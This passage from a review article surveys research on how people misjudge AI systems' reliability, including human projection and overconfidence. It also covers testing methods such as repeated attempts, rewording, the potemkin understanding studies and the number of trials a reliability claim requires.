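| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold but the worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, had the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence. This is probably because a better model gives more right answers, which raise people's expectations for the questions it still gets wrong.

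But the evidence for the reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and each is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could explain their order. The beliefs are also partly simulated, because they are BERT's estimates of what people would have thought after seeing each answer. All eight models are also long out of date, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

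Regardless of the ranking, the scores at 99% show that people would have given each model, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. Almost all the weight at 99% falls on wrong answers, so each score is close to people's average doubt about the questions that the model failed, which was a little under 40% for every model.

Survey participants made some of the misjudgements themselves. After seeing a correct answer to an economics problem about income and saving, they became more confident that the model could do a line of arithmetic with negative numbers. The largest Llama-2 model got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also worked out which position a footballer ended up playing after a series of swaps, but failed a puzzle that differed in little more than the players' starting positions.

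Qi and Wang (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a mathematical model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*. In the model, a worker with limited time uses AI on many projects and decides how much effort to put into each. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a larger AI always raises total output. A worker who overestimates the AI cuts back too much on effort, and over some range a larger AI then lowers output. A worker who underestimates it still gains from a larger AI, but more slowly. The model isn't based on experimental data, so it shows that such a loss is possible but not how often it happens.

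### Human difficulty as a guide to AI difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested one particular pattern that people might carry over from humans to machines. *Human projection* is the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is easy or hard for AI. They write the difficulty that a person perceives for the AI as

perceived difficulty = λ · (difficulty for people) + (1 − λ) · (difficulty for AI),

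where λ runs from 0 for no projection to 1 for full projection. They also assume that people think of an AI as having a single level of ability, as an examiner might think of a pupil. Success on a hard problem is then strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence of low ability.

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, answered 82% of the problems correctly. It failed about one in five whether the problems were easy or hard for people, so human difficulty did not predict which ones it would fail.

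On average, the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it about a 90% chance of being right on the problems people find easiest and 65% on those they find hardest. They overestimated ChatGPT on the easy problems and underestimated it on the hard ones. A separate group predicted how other people would do and expected a steeper fall, from 85% to 30%.

Participants then learned how ChatGPT had done on one more problem. A success raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for people, and a failure lowered them more if it was easy. Dreyfuss and Raux estimate that success on a problem that 80% of people fail raised confidence in ChatGPT by about 11 percentage points more than success on one that 10% fail. Failure on the easier problem lowered confidence by about 5 points more than failure on the harder one.

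For people who had never seen a record of ChatGPT's mistakes, it was reasonable to guess at first that it would struggle with the problems humans find hard. The guess misled them because this model's failures happened to follow a different pattern. Systems that prove research theorems would presumably solve nearly all of these school problems, so someone with the same expectations today would mostly underestimate them.

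Dreyfuss and Raux next tested whether feedback would correct the error. Participants worked through 60 problems, half at grade-school level and half at high-school level. For each one, they chose either a random person or the AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. Choosing people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones was the best plan, with an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Using the AI for everything would average 13.2, and using people for everything would average 10.1.

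Someone who projects fully will not settle on the mixed plan, because they will assume that an AI that beats people on the hard problems has more ability and should therefore beat them on the easy ones too. After all 60 rounds, 34% of the participants who had worked with a human-like AI still chose it for everything.

Part of that figure may be bad luck. A participant who tried people and the AI on 15 grade-school problems each would see the AI do at least as well about three times in ten by chance. A comparison between two versions of the experiment is stronger evidence for projection, because luck would have affected both groups alike. In one version, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and seemed to type its answers. In the other, participants used a "black box" described in neutral terms. Only 15% of the black-box group chose the AI for everything, and 73% found the best plan,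 compared with 55% of the Morgan group.

The black-box presentation also made people less confident in the AI generally, but they were still less likely to choose it for everything after the researchers adjusted for that. The improvement in decisions is less certain. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who chose the AI for everything, but it did not increase the share who found the best plan. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had not realised which problems were harder for people, so they labelled the school levels and ran the experiment again with 117 people. Only this smaller sample showed the improvement.

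### The effect of a silly mistake

Projection can also make people distrust a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey selects its replies from a bank of answers that people have written or checked, so the answers are sound, but it sometimes picks one meant for a different question.

Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real chatbot exchanges in which parents had rated the two answers as equally useless, but one as a much less reasonable misunderstanding of the question. As an illustration, suppose two parents ask which brand of car seat to buy. The chatbot tells one where in the car to install the seat and gives the other advice on brands of baby food. Neither answer is useful, but a person could conceivably make the first mistake and would be very unlikely to make the second.

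In the experiment, 905 current or expectant parents read three useful answers and then two useless ones. Half saw reasonable mistakes in the useless answers, and half saw unreasonable ones. Unreasonable mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones, and their trust by 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 49% of the parents who saw reasonable mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used it. These percentages are much weaker evidence than the choice of link because they represent only about 15 and 6 people.

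The extra distrust was largely undeserved. Parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, and an odd match is weak evidence of how often its matching fails. An absurd mistake may do less harm than a plausible one, because a parent who asked about car seats will notice at once that the answer is about baby food.

A later experiment did not find the same effect in a different setting. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. A random draw set the price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so they had an incentive to bid what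 they thought the chance was worth.

Seeing more errors led people to bid less, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents. But people who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who had seen errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment was large enough to detect a gap of about 5 cents, so a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. Bids were low even among people who had watched the tool succeed nine times out of ten. They bid an average of 27 cents for a 50-cent reward, which would be the right price for a 54% chance of winning it. They may have disliked risk or doubted their ability to write the prompts, but their bids show no sign of the excessive confidence that Brooks describes.

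Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an odd pattern of errors if they can see the pattern clearly. Their participants could, because all the errors fell at one end of a scale and a summary followed the ten attempts. Dewey's users saw two baffling mistakes with no pattern to learn. If this explanation is right, people fall back on projection when they know little else about a system. The diagram data also weakly support this, since errors on easy tasks may have mattered more to participants who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but that comparison was exploratory and needs its own test.

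### One general ability or several

People also have views about how an AI system's abilities in different subjects are related. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), Kelly, Kumar and colleagues asked 203 people to answer trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of 12 questions, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, who was either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners.

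Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12 on average, and a human partner to beat them by 0.8. Participants who saw the true scores after every set improved their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the sixteenth set, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Participants also expected an AI system that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person, though the performance of AI systems and people varied about equally across topics. Participants noticed some of the AI systems' strengths and weaknesses, but their estimates for each topic stayed too close to the overall average.

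Human projection alone does not explain this result, because someone who treated the AI as another person would expect its ability to vary across subjects as much as a person's. These participants expected it to vary less. Perhaps they thought of it as a machine that looks up facts about equally well on any topic. Expecting uniform ability leads people to rely on an AI system too much in its weak subjects and too little in its strong ones.

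Experience with one task can also affect expectations for the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers so that its accuracy varied by task. Each additional 10 points in a participant's final accuracy estimate for one task came with a starting estimate 3 to 4 points higher for the next.

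Some carry-over between tasks seems sensible, although Biswas and colleagues argue that rational users would start afresh with each one. A developer that builds a good grammar checker may well have built a good travel planner too. Carry-over becomes a problem when people are slow to correct their first guess, as these participants were. They changed their estimates in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. Suppose someone's initial confidence is equivalent to having seen seven successes in ten attempts. One more failure should lower the estimate from 70% to about 64% (seven in eleven), but a person who updates half as far would lower it only to about 67%.

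This carry-over can be consistent with Vafa and colleagues' finding that most answers change nothing, because the two experiments gave people different amounts of evidence. Vafa and colleagues showed one answer at a time, whereas each of Biswas and colleagues' participants went through 30 trials with the same assistant. People may infer nothing about travel planning from a single correct sentence, but a run of them creates a general impression of competence.

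Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper about using language models in place of human participants, warns that a model whose answers resemble people's on one test may not answer like people on a related one. Its example is a model that defines "metaphor" correctly but cannot tell which texts contain one, a task that would be easy for a person who gave the same definition.

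### Human-like wording

Critics often blame such misjudgements on language that describes programs as if they were people. McDermott's proposal to rename the "UNDERSTAND" loop "G0034" assumed that people were persuaded partly by the name. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a modern form of this idea on 815 people in the United States.

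Most participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions such as who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years.

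The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. With both kinds of technology combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured the hypothesis that wording had no effect, and the other was inconclusive. Opinions could still change. After reading articles about severe dangers from AI, a separate group of 97 people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. For the first of these changes, the data favoured a real shift by more than 100,000 to one.

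An article's content seems to affect readers much more than whether it says that a model "thinks", at least immediately. Years of such language might still have an influence that researchers cannot detect in a single session. Hou and colleagues also asked participants about AI in general, rather than asking them to predict whether a particular system would succeed at a particular task.

That may be why their result differs from Dreyfuss and Raux's. The people who worked with Morgan made repeated decisions about one system and saw its name, logo and typing effect while they learned about it. The black-box version changed all of those features at once and also signalled that the system was unfamiliar. It may have worked mainly by discouraging people from assuming too much, in which case removing human-like verbs from news articles would not have the same effect.

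### Knowing what to ask for

In most of these experiments the researchers chose the task, but ordinary users have to think of their own, and their idea of what a system can do limits what they try. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) uses *gulf of envisioning* to mean the distance between a user's first intention and a prompt that would get a good result. Conventional software narrows the choice with menus and buttons, whereas a chatbot's empty text box accepts any request.

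They divide the difficulty into three gaps. Users may not know how to turn their goal into a task that the model can do, how to word the instructions, or what a good result would look like. Their example is a user who types "Write a toast for Taylor". A better request would say that Taylor is the user's best friend and is retiring, and ask for a five-minute toast that includes a joke and mentions golf. Writing that request takes some of the same planning as writing the toast.

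This can distort a user's opinion of the model in either direction. Someone who sends the short request and gets a bland toast may conclude that the model writes bland toasts, when a fuller prompt would have produced a good one. A user who has not thought about what the toast should say has nothing to compare the draft with, and may accept a poor one because it reads smoothly. Subramonyam and colleagues base their account on research into how people write and solve problems and on an analysis of existing tools, and do not measure how often either error occurs.

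People also misjudge how much time AI will save them, even on tasks they understand well. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), participants expected AI to save them an average of 68.5 seconds per task. It saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks and no measurable time on easy ones. Participants expected it to speed up 18 of the 24 tasks, but the saving was statistically clear for only three, including summarising a long article. Professional programmers have also overestimated how much AI speeds up their work.

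People may mispredict even their own use of AI. For *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), researchers asked participants how they would like to do various tasks and then watched what they did. Almost nobody said they would use AI to think of another word for "enjoy", yet 54% did. Over a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. Many surveys record when people say they would rely on AI, so their results are an uncertain guide to when people actually do.

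### Learning where a system fails

Feedback helps people judge a system better, but the improvement is limited. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues' participants did most of their learning in the first few rounds, and some of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants still made the wrong choice after 60 rounds. If Anthis and colleagues are right, a clear pattern of errors should help more. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues suggest introducing people to an AI system's strengths and weaknesses before they start, and Vafa and colleagues suggest interfaces that show where a model performs well. Correcting workers' beliefs is also a remedy in Qi and Wang's model, and is most valuable for those who expect too much.

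It is uncertain how far these results apply to people who use current systems every day. Vafa and colleagues, Dreyfuss and Raux, and Kelly, Kumar and colleagues used AI systems from 2023 or earlier, and most of their participants were online volunteers who spent less than an hour on the task. The age of the models matters less for findings about what people expected than for findings about whether they were right. Biswas and colleagues and Anthis and colleagues controlled the AI's errors, so their results do not depend on how good any particular model was. But expectations also change as people gain experience, so Vafa and colleagues recommend repeating such surveys over time.

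It is also easier to learn how reliable an AI is from quiz questions than from ordinary use. Each question has a known answer, and in most of the experiments with feedback, participants found out immediately whether the AI had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a long contract may never learn that it left out an important clause. If so, they will count the summary as a success and trust the system a little more with the next contract.

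## Tests that repeat, reword and vary the task

People who use an AI system in ordinary work usually give it each task once and often cannot check the result, so they are slow to learn how dependable it is. A tester with an answer key can learn faster by repeating a task several times, rewording it, breaking one of the system's tools halfway through, or asking the system to use an idea it has just defined correctly.

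### Once in five attempts, or every time

Two similarly named measures summarise repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the share that it solves in all k attempts.

Suppose two agents each complete 60% of their tasks on average. The predictable agent always solves the same six tasks in ten and always fails the other four. The erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task, whatever happened on its earlier attempts. If both attempt each task five times, the predictable agent scores 60% on both measures. For the erratic agent,

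pass@5 = 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%, and pass^5 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 8%.

The system's developer could truthfully say that it can solve 99% of the tasks, even though a customer would find that it gets only 8% of them right every time.

The right measure depends on whether anyone can recognise a correct result. For proofs that a program can check, a high pass@k is enough. An airline passenger who asks for a refund gets the result of the agent's first attempt, so the airline needs a high pass^k.

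Rabanser and colleagues use a related score, *outcome consistency*. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a particular task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and its overall score is the average across tasks. An agent scores 1 if its results never change and 0 if it solves every task exactly half the time. The predictable agent scores 1 and the erratic one scores 0.04.

An early version of the paper used a faulty formula that gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results. Four readers spotted the mistake, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, explains the correction. The corrected score is still too high when there are few runs, because a short series of coin tosses tends to look more one-sided than the coin is. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.23 on average instead of 0.04.

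### Twelve metrics for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues studied how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, and found four concerns common to those fields. *Consistency* means behaving the same way under the same conditions. *Robustness* means continuing to work when conditions change. *Predictability* means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it will succeed. *Safety*, which they define narrowly, means that failures do limited harm. They measure these four with twelve metrics.

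Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. They used only the 26 airline tasks that passed an audit for errors.

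Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. In further runs, the researchers gave it five versions of each task reworded by GPT-4o. They also simulated faults, such as failed logins and broken tools, with a probability of 20%, and changed the data format, for example by renaming fields. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

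The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Newer models were moderately more reliable on τ-bench but hardly more reliable on GAIA. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA.

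These gains look small partly because of the scale. Reliability scores can vary less than accuracy because several metrics were already near their maximum for the oldest models, and even an agent that succeeded at random would get some credit for consistency. The most reliable agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect score and the least reliable 0.31, a bigger difference than it appears from the raw scores. Accuracy still varies more, with the best agent failing 20% of the tasks and the worst 83%.

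The agents' outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, and many solved a task on one run and failed it on the next. They tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and the cost of a task also varied. Runs varied even though the researchers had set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Some variation remains at that setting because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are.

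Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. The way consistency is calculated may also explain part of the pattern, because a weak agent can score high by failing the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but an agent that solves 17% of tasks must fail most tasks on most runs, so it cannot score below about 0.44 for outcome consistency, while an agent that solves half can score anything from 0 to 1. The least accurate agent in the tracker has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, and the lowest score belongs to an agent that solves 50% of tasks.

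The researchers measured robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its normal accuracy, capping the result at 1. Most agents kept more than 90% of their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. When the request was reworded, agents kept between 76% and 96% of their accuracy, and all 15 lost more accuracy than they did from the simulated faults. But this comparison depends on how severe the faults were, and an agent can retry a tool that fails one time in five.

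Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A well *calibrated* agent succeeds on, for example, 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. Calibration improved a lot in newer models, and scores across the 15 agents range from 0.36 to 0.93. But an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated and still gives its user no idea which results to check. *Discrimination* is the ability to report more confidence on successes than on failures. The agents' AUC for this was between 0.54 and 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The most accurate agent solved 80% of the tasks but scored 0.54, so its stated confidence would barely help users find the results that were wrong, about one in five.

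The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. One agent broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about half the maximum, and still scored 0.97. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a few disastrous violations.

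Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that other scaffolds might have given different results. The language model that judged safety may also have made mistakes, and setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. Some users want varied answers, such as a different list each time they ask for party ideas, so the researchers advise people to choose the metrics that suit their purpose.

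### The same question in different words

A robustness score based on average accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. If a new wording makes an agent fail three tasks it used to solve and solve three it used to fail, the score stays the same. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes one question at a time.

The researchers gave 13 models questions from two factual benchmarks and two mathematical ones, along with several rewordings of each question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, and automatic checks discarded any that seemed to change the meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92% to 98% of them. The researchers also turned off random word choice in the models' answers, so that differences between answers would come from the wording of the questions.

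Average accuracy usually changed by 5 percentage points or less, and never by more than 7.3. Results on individual questions (right, wrong or a refusal to answer) changed much more. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% right when each question was scored by its most common result across all wordings. Yet the two results differed for 14% of the questions. A small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, had exactly the same accuracy by both methods on another factual benchmark, although 23% of its results differed.

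Larger models were steadier, especially in mathematics. On a set of school problems, the share of results that changed with rewording fell from 18% for the smallest Qwen-3 model to 4% for the largest. GPT-4.1's share was only 3%, but for 15% of the problems it was right in some wordings and wrong in others. Inexact rewordings may have caused some of those failures, since a single one is enough to put a problem in this group. Faghih and colleagues repeated their checks with several stricter judges and reached the same conclusions.

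Models often answered at least one rewording correctly after getting the original question wrong. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but do not always retrieve it. That is probably true in many cases, but more wordings also give a model that guesses more chances to be right.

As a remedy, they told seven models to reword each question for themselves before answering it. Six of the models then gave more right answers, but only GPT-4.1 did so with almost no increase in wrong ones (its share of right answers rose from 39% to 42%). GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9% to 12%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 40% to 68% because it attempted many questions that it had previously declined.

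These models date from 2025 or earlier. The larger ones did better, which suggests that current models would do better too. But wording still affected the 2026 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

### Easy questions with no room for error

Kelly and colleagues combined repetition with rewording in *Humanity's First Exam*. They collected social-media posts that mocked AI systems for silly mistakes and identified the basic abilities involved, such as counting objects in a picture or following a simple formatting rule. They then wrote new questions for each ability. People had to be able to answer each question without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd coming from such a capable system. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to answer the question incorrectly at least once in four attempts. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four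 close variants.

Given four tries, the five best of the 18 models succeeded at least once on every family. Their scores were about 97% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all four tries had to be right. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

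A stricter rule would lower anyone's score. A person who is right 97% of the time on each of four questions, and whose errors are independent, gets all four right only 89% of the time. People also slip on easy questions, as the volunteers who took SimpleBench did. The models' failures are notable more for their kind than their number. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, such as counting mugs or reading the colours of a neon sign, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. These results matter less to a company that uses a model only to process text than to one that uses it to read photographs of damaged parcels.

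The rule that failures must look absurd also affects what the exam measures. A failure looks absurd when people assume the system must find the task easy, so the rule selects tasks on which people wrongly project their own abilities onto the system.

### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

Someone might object that this testing is a distraction, because reliability will follow if developers simply make models more capable. A system that solved every task would be perfectly consistent, and it could truthfully report 100% confidence every time.

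Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfect system. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that developers move on to harder tasks as models improve. Meanwhile, two agents with the same accuracy can behave very differently, as the predictable and erratic agents do.

How much a separate measure of consistency adds depends on the agent's accuracy. If an agent's runs are independent and its average success rate is a, then pass^k must lie between aᵏ and a. At 80%, the accuracy of the best agent in the tracker, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%, so accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. At 99.9%, pass^5 is between 99.5% and 99.9%, so measuring it separately would add almost nothing.

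But high accuracy on a benchmark guarantees consistency only on that benchmark. An agent could solve every task as the test's designers wrote it and still fail when customers use their own words. The objection is also little help to anyone choosing an agent this year, because they have to compare imperfect systems.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) varied the task itself rather than repeating or rewording it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, they tested whether a model that can define a concept can also do other things with it.

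Mancoridis and colleagues first ask why exams work for people. A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who wrongly believes that the middle line has eight will define a haiku incorrectly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. Because people misunderstand haikus in only a few, regular ways, a teacher can rule out every common misunderstanding with a handful of questions, perhaps just one. The researchers call such a set of questions a *keystone*.

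In their notation, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in H,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*.

The guarantee covers only interpretations in H. A language model might have an interpretation that no person would hold but that agrees with f* on every question in S and differs elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend. Their argument makes the sceptics' fourth premise precise: an exam designed for people can certify a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings resemble people's.

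Experiments can test whether actual models have such interpretations. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly.

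| Task | Published failure score | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The published score for recognising examples is twice the error rate, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled it so that 1 means guessing.

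A critic on the forum LessWrong complains in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* that this doubling inflates the results. That is fair for the recognition score, but the critic also halves the other two scores, which were never doubled. The critic's more serious objection is that students also memorise definitions they cannot use. If so, a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people, and the gap between defining and using is partly a human one too. Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give people the same tasks, so nobody can tell how much of the 40% is peculiar to models. The critic guesses that people would do better than the models, which seems likely for rhyme schemes and less obvious for game theory.

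The results also depend on the quality of the answer key. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether such a post shows the sunk cost fallacy, so some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may be defensible.

A single definition may be too short a test of whether a model understands a concept, so Mancoridis and colleagues also required the model to classify several examples correctly before they credited it with the concept. They then checked whether it could answer ten more questions. The extra requirement helped only modestly. But the model had to answer all ten correctly, and one that gets each question right 90% of the time would do that only 35% of the time. A failure under this rule may therefore be an occasional slip rather than a sign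 that the model misunderstands the concept in some strange way.

The notation has the same difficulty because it gives each model one fixed interpretation, whereas a model may label the same example differently on different occasions. Another experiment suggests that some of the models were inconsistent in a similar way. Each model wrote an example or a counterexample of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether its own text fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. Such a model may be better described as inconsistent than as confidently wrong in an inhuman way, and running each question several times would show which description fits.

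OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contradicted itself less than 2% of the time, so not all language models have this problem. In another experiment, models answered an exam question correctly, wrote new questions on the same concept, and then judged answers to them. o3-mini misjudged about a third of the answers, more than GPT-4o did, so its consistency about its own examples did not carry over to a different task.

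The experiments used only models from early 2025 or before, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. The argument about keystones does not depend on those rates, and it gives testers a reason to check that a new model can use a concept, even one it defines well. The benchmark is public, so anyone can run it on newer models and, just as usefully, on people.

### How many trials a reliability claim needs

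Even a perfect score on a small test is weak evidence of very high reliability. Suppose an agent completes n independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

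| Tasks completed without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The shortcut 3/n overstates the possible failure rate for very small samples, so the first two rows use the exact formula. An agent that handled all 26 airline tasks in Rabanser and colleagues' experiment correctly could still fail one customer in ten.

Supporting a claim of 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. The agent needs to be much more reliable than that to have a good chance of passing. If it fails once in 1,000 tasks on average, it will complete 3,000 without failure only 5% of the time. If it fails once in 10,000, it will do so 74% of the time.

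Not every use needs such a high standard. Rabanser and colleagues point out that people can review a coding assistant's suggestions before accepting them, but nobody catches the mistakes of an agent that works alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be helpful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

The calculation holds only for the conditions the testers sampled. According to Zhao, a simple count of this kind assumes that the test tasks are independent draws from the same mix of tasks the system will face in future use, that the system does not change, and that whoever judges the results does so accurately.

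Repeating a few tasks many times breaks the assumption that trials are independent. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks 30 times each. As evidence about a new task from the same source, its 3,000 successes are worth closer to 100 independent trials than to 3,000, so the upper bound on its failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. Estimating how often the agent will meet a task it cannot do requires a wide range of tasks, though repetition does show whether it is consistent.

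The mix of tasks can also change after a test, and the failure rate can change with it. An airline's AI agent might handle ordinary requests perfectly but mishandle half the requests from passengers whose flights a storm has cancelled. A test on 3,000 requests from calm weeks would find no failures, which would be accurate for those weeks. But if a storm came and stranded passengers made up 40% of callers, the agent would fail one caller in five.

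An inaccurate judge weakens the claim further. If a grader misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparent successes support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 0.2%. Human reviewers also miss failures, especially in long documents, so a large test can seem more precise than it is.

Testers looking for faults can deliberately choose hard cases, as Kelly and colleagues did, but the failure rate on hard cases is not the failure rate in use. Zhao compares looking for faults to a driving lesson, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner finds difficult, and measuring the failure rate in use to a driving exam. One set of tests can serve both purposes if the testers know how common each kind of case is. Suppose storm cancellations account for 2% of the airline's requests over a year. If the airline used half its tests on storm cancellations and the agent failed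 half of those, it would give that result a weight of 2%, so storms would add one percentage point to the agent's yearly failure rate. Testers can't weight the results of *Humanity's First Exam* this way, because nobody knows how often people ask a model to do tasks like counting mugs without steam.

Test evidence can become outdated when the model, its instructions or its tools change. Software engineers have methods for reusing some evidence from an earlier version, but these require a reason to believe that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. Such a reason can be hard to find for a language model, because rewording a request is sometimes enough to change the answer.

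## Audits of benchmarks and their grading

A benchmark score is only as reliable as the benchmark's tasks and grading. Researchers have checked several well-known benchmarks task by task and found faults that make AI systems look better or worse than they are, often both in the same benchmark.

### What a score is supposed to measure

A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. A test can give precise scores and still lack it. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, give the example of a health-care algorithm that predicted insurers' costs instead of patients' needs, and enrolled too few Black patients.

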